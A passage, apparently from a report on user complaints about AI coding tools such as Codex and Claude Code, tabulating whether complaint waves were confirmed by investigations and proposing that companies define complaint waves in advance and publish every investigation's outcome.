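| Codex, September and October 2025 | Several small faults and changes in use | Uncertain |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Three changes to the product | Largely, but not the decline that Vanik measured in February |
| Codex usage limits, June 2026 | Excessive background work and display errors | Largely, though some complaints continued after the fixes |

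Engineers who search a complicated product for a week will nearly always find a fault, so a fault shows that the users were right only if it started at the right time, affected enough people and caused the symptoms they described. A company could define a wave of complaints in advance, for example as a week in which complaints per active user are double the usual rate, and then publish the outcome of every investigation. It should also list confirmed faults that produced no wave, such as the deleted environment variables, to show how often users miss a regression.
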